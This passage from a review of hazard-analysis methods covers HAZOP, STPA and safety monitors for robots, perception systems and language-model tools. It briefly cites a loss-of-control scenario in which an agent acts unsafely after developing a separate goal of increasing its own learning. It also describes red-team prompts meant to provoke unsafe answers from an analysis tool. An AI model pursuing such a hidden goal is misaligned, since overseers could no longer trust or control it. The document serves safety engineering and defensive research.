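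In HAZOP terms, "no flow" of warm oil led to "less temperature" in the exchanger. HAZOP studies routinely consider both deviations, and an engineer who knew the steel could have identified the consequence. Esso had planned a HAZOP study of the plant but never carried it out. The Royal Commission that investigated the accident concluded that the study would probably have revealed the danger. It also found that Esso had not trained its operators to recognize the danger of cold metal or given them adequate procedures for a loss of oil flow.

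The plant was almost 30 years old, and companies disagree about whether to study plants that old. Some operators in the offshore survey thought that experience would already have revealed most design faults. Rushton and colleagues reject this argument for rare events. If a trip must fail no more than once in many thousands of years to keep the risk acceptable, 15 years without an accident is little evidence that it is reliable enough. At Longford, a lower limit on the exchanger's temperature would have seemed unnecessary before the day the pumps stayed off.

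The practitioners' explanation does not cover every case. T2's reactor, for example, exploded during an ordinary production batch.

### Automated studies

Engineers began trying to automate the search in the 1980s, both to save time and to make it more complete. Suokas and Karvonen (1985), in *A comparison of automatic fault tree construction with hazard and operability study*, tested a program that built fault trees, diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to its possible causes. They compared its results with HAZOP studies of part of a phenol plant and of a feed system for black liquor, a by-product of papermaking. The program missed some of the hazardous deviations that the teams had found, mainly because its models of components were incomplete, but it identified some causes more accurately than the teams did.

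Later programs produced whole HAZOP worksheets. Pasman and Rogers review about 20 years of these programs in *HAZOP*. One of them, HAZID, read a description of the plant and used rules to trace how a deviation in one piece of equipment would affect the next. Only about 10 to 30 percent of its scenarios were correct and useful. Other developers reported much better results, but nobody had run all the programs on the same plant to compare them.

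The 10 to 30 percent figure measures how well a program separates useful scenarios from the rest, not how many of the plant's dangers it finds. If a program lists 500 scenarios and 100 are useful, a team has to read the other 400 to find them, and the plant may still have dangers missing from the list. Trevor Kletz was impressed by another of these programs, from Purdue University, but warned in 1997 that some hazards depend on conditions that a team member knows about and the piping diagram does not show.

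Large language models removed the need to write rules for each type of equipment. In *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT for possible causes of hazards in three versions of a simple system. They found useful information in 64 percent of the responses and concluded that such models might be useful to human analysts.

In a harder test, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026, *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*) gave four models, including GPT-4o and versions of Gemini and Llama, the same piping diagram and instructions, then compared the resulting worksheets with one prepared by experts. All four models scored above 86 percent on a measure of similarity to the experts' worksheet, yet only 19 to 37 percent of their scenarios were valid.

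Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. Even at the highest validity rate in the study, only about 13 would have been valid. The models' safeguards also relied heavily on procedures, which work only if people follow them.

The models in that test are several generations old. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, on a related task from the car industry. In this task, engineers identify what could go wrong in a given driving situation and rate each hazard by how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be and whether people could avoid it. These ratings determine how strict the safety requirements must be. The study drew on 3,000 industrial cases, all involving a car that produces driving force when it should not.

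| Task | Best score (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Identify the people at risk | 1.00 |
| Match the experts' chain of events | 0.20 |
| Assign the overall risk class | 0.26 |

The score for risk class is demanding because it gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. But the models sometimes underrated the risk, putting 15 percent of the cases that needed special safety requirements into the class that needs none. When the researchers asked them to write out their reasoning first, the figure rose to 41 percent. Two engineers who reviewed the same material separately agreed about 90 percent of the time, although they were checking existing answers, which is easier than producing new ones. GPT-5.5 has since been superseded too, so these scores may understate what current models can do.

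Researchers have also tried language models on methods other than HAZOP. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety analysis in the era of large language models*, used ChatGPT to apply STPA to a car's automatic emergency brake and to a system that manages demand for electricity. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and a second systems-based method without help, and found weaknesses in both models' work.

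Other groups keep engineers in charge and use the model for a first draft. In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) gave a model detailed prompts and worked examples for a portable water production system, then had experts review the result. The workflows in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) can generate about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes, but Liang and Sin could not score the rows against real industrial studies because few are available. An engineer who spent two minutes checking each row would need almost seven hours and would check only what the model had listed.

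### What engineers stop looking for

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that a model's draft can make the final analysis worse even if everything in it is correct. Engineers who start from the model's list tend to think in its categories and spend their time checking its entries. They may doubt a hazard they noticed if it isn't on the list. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes may also shorten the schedule.

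Siddique puts illustrative numbers on this. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85 percent of the safety issues and a model finds 65 percent. The results then depend on who goes first:

| Way of working | Share of issues found |
|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 85% |
| Engineer reviews the model's list | 68% |
| Three engineers and the model work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| Engineer works first, then asks the model what is missing | 90% |

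To get the 68 percent, Siddique starts with the 65 percent that the model finds. The engineer could normally find 85 percent of what remains, but four factors reduce that ability. The model's categories leave 80 percent of it, the time spent checking leaves 30 percent of that, self-doubt leaves 70 percent and the shorter schedule 60 percent:

0.80 × 0.30 × 0.70 × 0.60 ≈ 0.10

The engineer therefore works at about a tenth of normal ability and adds only 3 percentage points.

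The conclusion depends on these factors, and nobody has measured any of them in safety engineering. If reading the draft did not make engineers search less hard, the same formula would give 95 percent, better than any row in the table. Siddique cites some evidence for the concern from other work, an experiment with 758 consultants in which those who used AI did 19 percentage points worse on a task beyond its abilities.

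Siddique calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers analyze a system under each arrangement. Until someone runs them, having the engineers go first is the more cautious choice, and it fits existing practice. The facilitators in MacGregor's three HAZOP studies made private notes on likely hazards before the meetings but left the causes column blank to avoid leading the team.

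## Guide words adapted to machine learning and AI systems

ICI was checking the computer controls in its plants by 1988, and other engineers began proposing HAZOP studies of computers in 1992. Several of them replaced the piping diagram with a diagram of data flows, so that analysts examined signals between programs instead of fluids in pipes. Pumfrey (1999), in *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*, reviews these versions and develops another, called SHARD, through trials with British Aerospace. An analyst using SHARD considers whether each signal could be missing, unwanted, early, late or wrong. A wrong value is a coarse error if the receiving program can detect it, such as a speed of −40 km/h for a car moving forward, and a subtle error if it cannot, such as 52 km/h when the true speed is 48. Subtle errors are a particular problem in machine learning, because a trained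 model's wrong answer often looks like a right one.

### Light in place of fluid

Problems for a program that interprets camera images can start before there is any data, so *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) begins its analysis at the light source. It treats information as flowing from there through the air, off the objects in a scene, into the camera and finally into the program. These stages are the nodes, and the intent is for the program to get all the information it needs to interpret the scene. The paper keeps the seven standard guide words and adds ten words or pairs of words for space and time, such as "close" and "remote".

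With 52 parameters and 17 guide words, the team had 884 combinations to consider. The work took a year and produced 947 entries. One entry, "No texture", covers objects such as a blank wall, which gives a program nothing to match when it compares the views from two cameras. Another covers identical objects in a regular row, where the program may match the wrong ones.

Six experts used the entries as a checklist to judge three popular image datasets used to test programs that estimate distance with two cameras. They decided that 289 entries applied to this task. The dataset with the best coverage included only 76 of them, so a program could do well on it without being tested on the other 213.

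Zendel and colleagues then checked whether the entries described real difficulties. Experts outlined the areas of the images that matched an entry, and the team ran six programs on the images. For all six, error rates in the outlined areas were 1.05 to 2.23 times as high as in the images as a whole, depending on the program and the collection. Error rates in randomly placed boxes of the same size were close to those for the whole image. *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (2017), a follow-up with nine programs and five collections, also found that flagged images tended to be the difficult ones.

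This is the most thorough test of any adaptation in this section, but it does not show that guide words were necessary to find the difficult areas. An experienced engineer already knows that blank walls cause trouble, and the study did not compare its list with one that experts wrote without guide words. It also produced situations to test rather than operating limits; the entry for "no texture", for example, has no figure for how little texture is too little.

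### Faults that begin in training

A trained model can fail because of something that happened during its development, such as a mislabeled photograph. Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, try to catch such faults with a method called HILLS. They applied it to an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and an object-recognition model to find its dock. They divided the system into three levels and studied each one separately:

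| Level | Node | Deviation | Cause | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vehicle | Data link from camera to model | No action | No data from the sensor | Add acoustic guidance |
| Development of the model | Labeling | Wrong label | People make mistakes | Check the labels; keep the model's reliability for critical objects above X |
| Inside the model | Feature extraction | Imprecise extraction | Too few layers | Use a deeper model |

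The published tables give no design intent for any node. The intent is easy to guess for the camera link but not for a group of layers inside the model, because training determines what the layers do and no designer writes it down. "Imprecise extraction" therefore cannot be checked against a stated range.

HILLS keeps "no" and redefines "more", "less" and "part of". For example, "less" refers to the amount of data. HILLS also adds "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" and, for data that people cannot label, "incapable". "Incomplete" is close to the older "part of", and "wrong" covers much of "other than", but "perturbed" adds a prompt to consider an attacker who tampers with the data.

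The analysis led to several proposed design changes, including the acoustic guidance and a monitor that checks the camera for blank images. It also produced a limit, X percent, but gave no value for X. Finding X would take the same kind of work as setting a trip. Suppose the vehicle meets 1,000 critical objects a year, a backup sensor catches nine out of ten that the model misses, and the owner accepts one collision in ten years. The model can then miss one object a year, so X, the share it must detect, is 99.9 percent. An engineer could learn from a HAZOP worksheet that there is a backup sensor, but the three figures have to come from operating records, tests and the owner.

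Qi and colleagues also sketch a network of probabilities to connect causes at different levels, but they made up the probabilities for illustration. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) instead uses HAZOP to find hazards and a fault tree to calculate how component failures spread. The HILLS paper does not compare its findings with failures of the vehicle or with those of another method.

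### A car's picture of the road

Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, look only at the result of perception, which avoids the problem of what a layer is meant to do. In a self-driving car, the result is an internal picture of the surroundings, which the car uses to make decisions. The intent is for that picture to match the road closely enough for safe driving. The node is a function such as lane centering, and the parameters are the pieces of information that function relies on, such as the curve of the lane ahead.

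They dropped "before" and "after", because what matters is the finished picture and not the order in which the car identified things. They kept the other standard guide words and added "intermittent". Most of their examples are real errors:

| Guide word | Meaning for perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | The system misses something relevant | A detector misses pedestrians partly hidden by trees |
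| More | It finds more things than there are | An aircraft taxiing aid picks up joints in the concrete along with the painted lines |
| As well as | It finds something that is not there | A Tesla displays a cloud formation as a crossing truck |
| Other than | It puts something in the wrong class | A Tesla takes the moon for an amber traffic light |
| Late | It identifies something too late | An Uber test car identifies a pedestrian 1.2 seconds before hitting her |
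| Intermittent | Its answer changes from image to image | The same Uber car keeps reclassifying the pedestrian |

In the 2018 Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement each time it reclassified her, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. A HAZOP team that did not know the record was discarded could have written "intermittent classification" on a worksheet and judged it harmless.

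Molloy and McDermid then worked through lane centering with a camera and cruise control with radar. Some of the results are design requirements, such as that the car should reject impossible readings like a negative distance to the vehicle in front. They mention a medical device that caused two deaths partly because it did not respond to impossible values.

The causes column is less useful. The same few entries, such as a faulty camera, misread data or a value out of range, appear in row after row. In the tank example, the engineer could work out from the second pump how fast the level could rise, but no one can work out from "Incorrect interpretation of camera data" how large the error could be or how long it could last.

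The main number in the paper comes from a United Nations regulation, which limits a car's sideways acceleration under automatic steering to 3 meters per second squared in normal operation. The acceleration depends on the car's speed and the radius of the bend:

Sideways acceleration = speed² ÷ radius

Suppose a bend has a radius of 200 meters and the car measures it as 300, which is the deviation "less curvature". The car calculates that it can take the bend at 30 meters per second (108 km/h), because 30² ÷ 300 gives an acceleration of 3 m/s², which is the limit. On the real bend the acceleration is 30² ÷ 200, or 4.5 m/s², 50% over the limit. To stay within the limit despite such an error, the car would have to plan for an acceleration of only 2 m/s². The guide word identifies the variable and the regulation supplies the limit, but only tests of the camera can show whether a 100-meter error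 is likely.

Molloy and McDermid used the Uber crash to help choose their guide words, so describing it well is not independent evidence that the words work. They were starting a trial on a small delivery robot in a university building. They also suspect that some of the words overlap and that several might, with experience, reduce to "false positive" and "false negative".

### Failures used as guide words

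*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) adapts the method for factories. Chambers works for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which funded the work but has not adopted it as policy. The example is a self-driving flatbed that carries materials between machines and must avoid people, pallets and other vehicles. The nodes are the vehicle's subsystems, such as navigation and path planning. The worksheet has no column for design intent, though the presentation describes the vehicle's overall mission.

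The five guide words in the worksheet are "misinterpretation", "bias amplification", "overconfidence", "drift" and "generalisation failure". Under "misinterpretation", the vehicle mistakes a shiny floor for open space. Under "drift", its performance gets worse as the factory changes. The worksheet's recommendations include more varied training data and software to detect drift, but the worksheet includes no numerical limit for acceptable drift.

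The presentation has numbers elsewhere, in a layer of protection analysis. This method multiplies the yearly frequency of a fault by the chance that each safeguard fails. For a collision caused by drift, Chambers starts with one navigation error in ten years and lists four safeguards:

| Safeguard | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| Software that detects abnormal behavior | 1 in 10 |
| Operator who can take over remotely | 1 in 10 |
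| Separate laser-based collision avoidance | 1 in 100 |
| Emergency stop button | 1 in 10 |

Together they give one collision in a million years, ten times better than the target of one in 100,000. But the remote control and the stop button both depend on a person noticing the problem. If they count as one safeguard, the result only just meets the target. Chambers also warns that the detection software may fail along with the main AI if both learned from similar data. If that software is also left out, the result is one collision in 10,000 years, ten times the target rate.

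Chambers describes the case study as practical evidence for the approach. But the worksheets are labeled conceptual, and the presentation reports no trial on a real vehicle and no comparison with accidents.

### What users expect

A system can work exactly as its designers intended and still treat people badly. Menon and Rainer (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, therefore measure deviations from the user's expectations. The version of their X-HAZOP family of methods for ethical hazards uses eight guide words, most of them standard: "early", "late", "never", "as well as", "reverse", "more", "less" and "opposite". A node can be something the system does or a characteristic such as its appearance or autonomy. For example, the team might ask what would happen if a robot had less autonomy than its user expected.

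Five people with backgrounds in ethics, safety, architecture and storytelling tried the method on Ari, an assistive robot with a touch screen. They identified robot addiction, loss of privacy and erosion of the user's confidence using the guide word "more", and deception and loss of trust using "opposite". They also identified a change in what an activity means to someone once a robot takes part in it. The usual lists include neither this hazard nor the erosion of confidence.

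The workshop produced a list of hazards and some ideas for different robot functions, but no operating limits. It ran out of time before covering every guide word. The participants thought they would have missed several hazards without the method, but no second group looked for hazards without it. The participants also considered the discussion that followed the guide words more useful than the guide words themselves. Menon and Rainer present the workshop as a proof of concept that still needs full validation.

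### Language models and agents

No published study appears to have applied the guide words node by node to an agent built on a language model. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, include HAZOP among more than 100 risk strategies that could help with language models, but they do not carry out a HAZOP study. Researchers analysing hazards in such systems have tended to use STPA. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) includes a scenario in which an agent acts unsafely because it has developed a separate goal of increasing its own learning. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, also build on STPA and use a language model for part of the analysis. They note that developers of machine-learning products rarely use any traditional hazard analysis.

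Having to list the nodes in advance is one obstacle to a HAZOP study of an AI system. *ARGOS* (2026), which covers robots that follow spoken or written instructions, objects to methods that start from a fixed list of functions such as "navigate" and "lift". Users can request tasks that nobody listed, and the danger may depend on the request. For example, a robot that safely carries a cup across a room may be unsafe carrying a pan of hot oil past a child, even though both tasks use the same functions.

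*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes tests for people who make safety decisions about advanced AI. One of them uses guide words to test the person's understanding more than the AI system. The decision maker has 90 minutes, without automated help, to find new reasons to doubt the safety argument, using the prompts "no", "partial", "wrong level", "deferred", "assumed" and "as-if".

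Another test in the same set asks the decision maker to find two or three errors planted in a plausible analysis. Researchers could also use planted errors to test guide words, by giving one group the standard words, another group the new ones and a third group none, and counting the errors each group finds. None of the studies above made this comparison.

### Guide words or a checklist

"More" can apply to anything that has an amount, including a parameter that nobody has had trouble with before. "Drift" names a failure that engineers already know about. A team that works through a list of such names is using something closer to a checklist. Standard guide words can express some of Chambers's deviations, and they also suggest others that the new words leave out:

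| New guide word | Standard equivalent | A related deviation the new word does not suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | More confidence | Less confidence: the vehicle keeps stopping for obstacles it could safely pass |
| Misinterpretation | A reading other than the true one | No reading: the camera goes blank |
| Bias amplification | Part of the training data | Other data as well as the training data: faulty records get in |

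The missing deviations can matter. If a vehicle keeps stopping for no reason, workers may switch off its collision avoidance.

The standard grid of guide words and parameters also makes gaps easier to see. In a "what-if" review, a team asks freer questions with the help of a prepared checklist. According to UK Ministry of Defence guidance, oversights in such a review are hard to detect because it has no formal structure to audit. The published excerpt from Chambers's worksheet pairs each guide word with a single parameter, so a reader cannot tell whether anyone considered, for example, drift in the sensor input.

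Two of the adaptations suggest that the standard guide words still work on new systems. Zendel and colleagues found a meaning for most combinations that used these words, but the guide words they added for time did not suit parts of the system such as the air and the camera's optics. In the robot workshop, the standard word "more" helped participants identify a hazard missing from the usual lists.

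A checklist can remind a team of failures it has never seen. Pumfrey points out that ICI's early method for computers, called CHAZOP (computer HAZOP), was really a checklist drawn from a large database of incidents. Checklists can also save time. The vision checklist took a year to create, but other teams can now reuse it. It had grown to more than 1,000 entries by the time of Zendel's dissertation, *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*. Developers of AI agents can already choose among several lists of known risks. *AgentDoG* (2026) includes failures such as giving a tool the wrong parameters or trusting its output without checking. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), written for auditors, includes an agent that reads too much into an instruction and deletes something.

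The case for "drift" as a guide word is that many safety engineers do not know how trained models fail. A chemical engineer who can trace "less flow" to a worn pump or a blocked pipe may have no causes to suggest for "less accuracy". "Drift" also draws attention to gradual change in a system whose design has stayed the same, which a one-time study can easily miss. Chambers recommends repeating the assessment throughout the system's life for this reason.

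But this is a reason to give the team a better list of causes, and the worksheet already has a column for those. "Less accuracy" can be the deviation, with drift, a dirty lens and a faulty software update as its causes. Listing the causes separately also helps the team set limits. Drift may lower accuracy over months, which leaves time for a person to respond to an alarm, while a faulty update can lower it at once and may need an automatic stop.

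## From a list of hazards to rules a machine can check

A recommendation such as "reject impossible readings" is written for an engineer. Before a computer can check it, someone has to define exactly which readings are impossible. In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a framework called guaranteed-safe AI, which depends on exact definitions of this kind. In mathematical terms, a world model describes how an AI system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model. ARIA, a British government research agency, set up a program called Safeguarded AI to develop the approach.

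The verifier takes the specification as given. If the specification forbids collisions but not acid spills, a robot that spills acid can pass. Someone therefore has to work out which outcomes to forbid, and a hazard analysis is one way to do that. The closest precedent comes from LAAS, a research laboratory in Toulouse, which has used guide words to find hazards in robots and then turned them into rules for a separate safety device.

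### Guide words for people and robots

Guiochet (2016), in *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, replaces the piping diagram with diagrams in UML, a notation that software engineers use to describe systems. One kind lists the robot's tasks and the conditions that must hold before, during and after each. Another shows the messages that pass between person and robot, including gestures and physical contact. A third shows the robot's operating modes and what makes it switch between them. The analyst applies guide words to the elements of these diagrams and so doesn't have to make up a list of parameters.

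One of the robots is a motorized walker that helps elderly patients stand up. That task has nine conditions, one of which is that the robot is in front of the patient. With six guide words, the nine conditions give 54 possible deviations. Applying "no" to the robot's position produces a patient who tries to stand while the robot is in the wrong place, and who may fall. The analysis of another condition, that the battery has enough charge for the patient to stand up and sit down again, includes these two rows:

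| Guide word | Deviation | Effect | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The robot starts lifting with too little charge | It stops partway, and the patient loses balance or falls | Work out the worst-case power consumption in advance, and rely on the lowest estimate of the charge |
| Other than | The charge is sufficient, but the robot reads it as too low | It refuses to start, and the patient is confused | None |

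The first row calls for a lower limit on the charge and even shows how to calculate it.

In HAZOP-UML, a single analyst applies the guide words, so a full team does not have to meet. People who know the robot first help draw the diagrams, and experts later review the results and any assumptions the analyst made. For each of three robots, this took less than half a month of one person's time and found between 16 and 28 hazards. Guiochet does not expect the method to find every hazard. It focuses on interactions between people and robots, so sharp edges and electric shocks need a different analysis.

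### The robot with an extended arm

The second stage, SMOF (the Safety Monitoring Framework), produces a set of rules for a safety monitor. The monitor is a device with its own sensors and its own means of intervening, much like a trip that is separate from the operators' gauge. In *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking*, Machin, Dufossé and colleagues demonstrate the method on a factory robot, a wheeled base with an arm on top, which carries boxes of parts among human workers.

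The robot uses a sensor that measures the distance from its base to an obstacle to keep the base from colliding with it. If the arm sticks out past the base, it can hit someone before the base reaches them. Very slow movement is tolerable, so the hazard can be written in ordinary language as a rule that the arm must not extend beyond the base when the robot moves faster than a certain speed, V₀.

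To make this checkable, the engineer chooses variables that the monitor can observe. Here they are the speed of the base and whether the arm is folded above it. The condition that must always hold is then:

speed < V₀, or arm folded

Machin and colleagues leave V₀ as a symbol because the method works the same way for any value. To illustrate a simpler speed limit, they suppose that harm becomes inevitable above 3 meters per second and have the monitor brake above 2, which leaves a margin of 1 meter per second. *Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) explains that the size of the margin has to come from a worst-case analysis of how the robot moves and how long the monitor takes to detect the problem and react. If a robot can gain 2 meters per second every second and its brakes need half a second to take effect, its speed can rise by 1 meter per second in that time, so the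 margin must be at least that large. Engineers use the same subtraction to set a trip below a tank's safe limit.

The margin divides the speed into three ranges. The monitor can detect only two arm positions, so the arm has no margin. Three ranges and two positions make six states, one of which breaks the rule. The engineer next lists the monitor's possible actions. It can apply the brakes, and it can prevent the arm from extending, but only while the arm is still folded.

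A model checker, a program that explores every sequence of states a model allows, then searches for routes to the forbidden state. It tries out interventions in the warning states, from which the robot could reach the forbidden state in one step. A set of interventions, called a strategy, is acceptable only if the robot can never reach the forbidden state but can still reach all the others. Without the second condition, keeping the brakes on permanently would be acceptable.

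The program found three strategies. All of them keep the robot safe, but two include two states in which the robot can't remain, because the monitor immediately forces it out. The researchers chose the third, which has only one such state:

| Speed | Arm folded | Arm extended |
|---|---|---|
| Well below V₀ | No intervention | No intervention |
| Within the margin below V₀ | Monitor keeps the arm folded | Monitor brakes |
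| V₀ or above | Monitor keeps the arm folded | Forbidden |

The researchers had already found this strategy by looking at a drawing of the six states. A computer search becomes more useful with three or more variables, when a drawing is hard to follow.

### When no strategy passes

If the monitor can only brake, the program finds no strategy for the same robot. Braking whenever the speed enters the margin would prevent the accident, but the robot could then never exceed V₀, even with its arm folded. Masson points out that braking alone is acceptable if the robot can do its work at lower speeds, and the monitor then never has to interfere with the arm. The second test therefore needs something like a design intent for the robot.

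A second rule for this robot sets a lower maximum speed when a box is on the base, because the box could slide off. The program again found no strategy at first. The monitor could brake but had no control over when a box appeared, so the only safe course was to keep the robot slow all the time. Machin and colleagues then assumed that only the robot's own arm puts boxes on the base, and let the monitor observe the gripper. With these changes the program found 32 strategies. All are safe in the model, but none covers a worker who breaks the rules and puts a box on the robot by hand.

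Engineers can also weaken the rule. The robot must not tilt a box of parts too far, but the monitor could not stop the gripper from picking up a box when it was already tilted. The industrial partner said that parts falling in the storage area would not fall far, so the engineers applied the rule only outside that area. Masson writes that engineers could instead keep the original rule by letting the monitor lock the gripper, but this costs more because the lock has to be reliable enough for a safety device.

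Masson also applied the whole process to a robot from the French company Sterela that measures the brightness of airport runway lights at night. Together with figures for the factory robot from Guiochet and from Masson, Machin and colleagues (2016), in *Safety MOnitoring Framework (SMOF)*, the counts show how much the list shrinks on the way to a monitor:

| | Factory robot | Airport robot |
|---|---|---|
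| Deviations considered | 2,520 | 1,623 |
| Deviations with harmful effects | 100 | 97 |
| Hazards | 28 | 10 |
| Rules for the monitor | 7 | 4 |

The factory robot's hazards led to 13 conditions, but the monitor could enforce only seven. At the airport, people have to handle most of the remaining hazards. For example, the control tower must confirm that the robot has been sent to a runway with no planes.

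One of the airport rules began with the guide word "other than". The operator could load a map other than the right one, and the robot might then drive into a prohibited zone. The rule sets a limit on the robot's distance from the zone, because a wrong map isn't a quantity that can be given a limit. The recommendation was to mark the zones physically, so that the robot can detect them even with the wrong map, and to have the monitor stop the robot when it gets too close. The robot then can't move until an operator fetches it. This fails the usual second test, so the engineers had to relax the test and accept the interruption.

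Another of the monitor's rules, that the robot must not move while its communication link is down, took more thought. If a plane has to make an emergency landing, the robot must leave the runway. The engineers did not trust its battery, navigation and motors enough to let it drive away by itself, so they decided that an operator should go and get it. The operator has to know where the robot is, and might not if it moved while the link was down. Masson reports that no method exists for turning a hazard into a rule, and that this step depends on the engineer's expertise.

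The search program could not find a strategy for the collision rule. The robot has to hold its sensor 15 to 20 centimeters above lamps without hitting them, and a realistic model of the space around it had 94 warning states. A thorough search took too long, and a quicker one ran for four minutes and found nothing. The researchers then wrote a strategy themselves, based on a simpler model. The monitor stops the robot when a tall obstacle gets close and restricts its turns when a low one, such as a lamp, is near the sensor arm. The model checker proved that this strategy passes both tests. Checking a strategy may therefore be feasible even when a program cannot find one.

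According to LAAS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems*, the researchers have also applied SMOF to a robot that feeds livestock. All three robots move through physical space, where the monitor can measure speeds and distances.

### Turning a hazard into a constraint

STPA, Leveson's alternative to HAZOP, is easier to apply where there is little to measure. The analysts first list losses, meaning harm to anything stakeholders value, and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of the system's controllers and what each one controls, with commands going one way and feedback the other. For each command, they ask whether giving it, withholding it or giving it at the wrong time could create a hazard. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might do any of these, such as missing feedback or an inaccurate model of the situation.

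Turning an unsafe action around gives a constraint. For an AI system that pays invoices, the steps might look like this:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Loss | The company loses money |
| Hazard | Money goes to a supplier that has delivered nothing |
| Unsafe control action | The system sends a payment when nobody has confirmed the delivery |
| Constraint | The system must not send a payment until someone has confirmed the delivery |

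The last two rows describe nearly the same thing, one as a danger and the other as a prohibition. A HAZOP team that found "payment before delivery" would still have to choose between a limit, a device and a procedure. The STPA constraint is already a condition on an action, but a computer can't check it until it has a machine-readable record of deliveries that a fraudster can't easily forge.

In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon tried STPA on three kinds of AI system: a linear regression model, a reinforcement learning system and a transformer that generates images from text. The regression model, under development in the Netherlands, predicts which premature babies are likely to develop sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The researchers found that the main steps of STPA worked on all three systems with a few adaptations, and they used the experience to write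 a guideline called PHASE.

Among other advantages, they say the method can reveal harm that builds up from problems that look minor to the different people handling them, and that it links each harm to someone who could prevent it. The evidence is mostly the researchers' own account of doing the analyses, plus comments from four people who tried an early draft of the guideline. This evidence shows that STPA can be used on such systems, but not what share of their hazards the method finds.

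### Rules for systems built on language models

Two projects from 2026 go further and connect a hazard analysis to rules that software enforces. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) applies such rules to robots that take commands in ordinary language, such as "bring the hot coffee to my daughter". Its system, SafeGate, uses a language model to look for hazards before the robot plans. The model considers the task alone, then the surroundings, then the person the robot is serving. At each of these three levels it checks for physical, psychological and operational hazards and for dangerous after-effects, filling in a table of 12 cells.

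The model then matches each hazard to a template in a library that people wrote, based on an international safety standard for personal care robots. From this point the decision follows fixed rules:

| Result of the analysis | Decision |
|---|---|
| A severe hazard that nothing can prevent, such as throwing a knife at someone | Reject |
| A severe hazard that may or may not be preventable | Ask the user |
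| A hazard with no template | Hold the command until someone adds one |
| Missing information that is critical to safety, such as the daughter's age | Ask the user |
| A critical hazard that the model is unsure about | Ask the user |
| None of these | Authorize, with a contract |

The task contract combines the conditions from the matching templates. Some must hold throughout the task, some only before a particular action, and others stop the robot at once. For the coffee, the contract might require the cup to stay upright, forbid the robot to let go before the daughter has a grip on it, and stop the robot if a child runs into its path. Z3, a program that checks whether logical conditions are consistent, tests the robot's plan against the contract. Other software monitors the robot while it works.

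Obi and colleagues tested SafeGate on 230 commands, in 30 simulated scenarios and on a real robot. It accepted significantly fewer unsafe or defective commands than other safety systems or language models alone, while still accepting a high share of the harmless ones. Experts had labeled the commands in advance, so the result shows how well SafeGate handles dangers that experts already recognize. SafeGate stops a command if a hazard has no template. Its weak point, shown in the last row of the table, is that the fixed rules can't detect a hazard the language model has overlooked, so they authorize the task.

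The other project concerns tools that use a language model to draft STPA analyses. These tools can be dangerous too, for example if they cite a safety standard that does not exist. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to such tools, treating the language model, the checking software and the engineer on call as controllers. The analysis produced 29 rules, eight for the system around the model and 21 for what the model writes. Each rule is linked to the code that enforces it.

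One hazard was that someone might email a report that still contained errors. The resulting rule blocks PDF and email versions until automatic checks find no errors, or until an engineer overrides the block and gives a written reason. The tool always saves a plain version so the engineer can see what to correct.

Tetteh and colleagues tested the 21 writing rules with 20 prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers. The average safety score rose from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made no difference. This test measured the effect of putting the rules in the model's instructions, not how often the checks in the code stop a bad report.

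In another experiment the tool analyzed its own design. A pair of strong models recovered all eight machinery rules, but a weaker pair recovered only three. As in a HAZOP study, the list depends on who does the analysis. The researchers also withdrew an early result that longer sets of rules made the tool find more of the hazards specific to AI tools. When they repeated the test with the models' randomness removed, the effect disappeared, and the tool found the most of these hazards with no rules.

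### Thresholds and permissions

The rules for the robots that move through physical space look different from those for the language-model tool:

| System | Hazard | Rule | What the monitor checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory robot | Extended arm hits a worker | Brake when the speed gets close to V₀ | Meters per second |
| Airport robot | Robot enters a prohibited zone | Stop at a set distance from the zone | Meters |
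| Airport robot | Nobody can find the robot | Stop when communication fails | Seconds since the link failed |
| Coffee-carrying robot | Hot drink spills on someone | Do not let go until the person has a grip | Whether a condition holds |
| Safety-analysis tool | A faulty report circulates | Do not email it until the errors are gone | Whether a condition holds |
| Safety-analysis tool | Nobody can trace a result | Record every use of the model | Whether a record exists |

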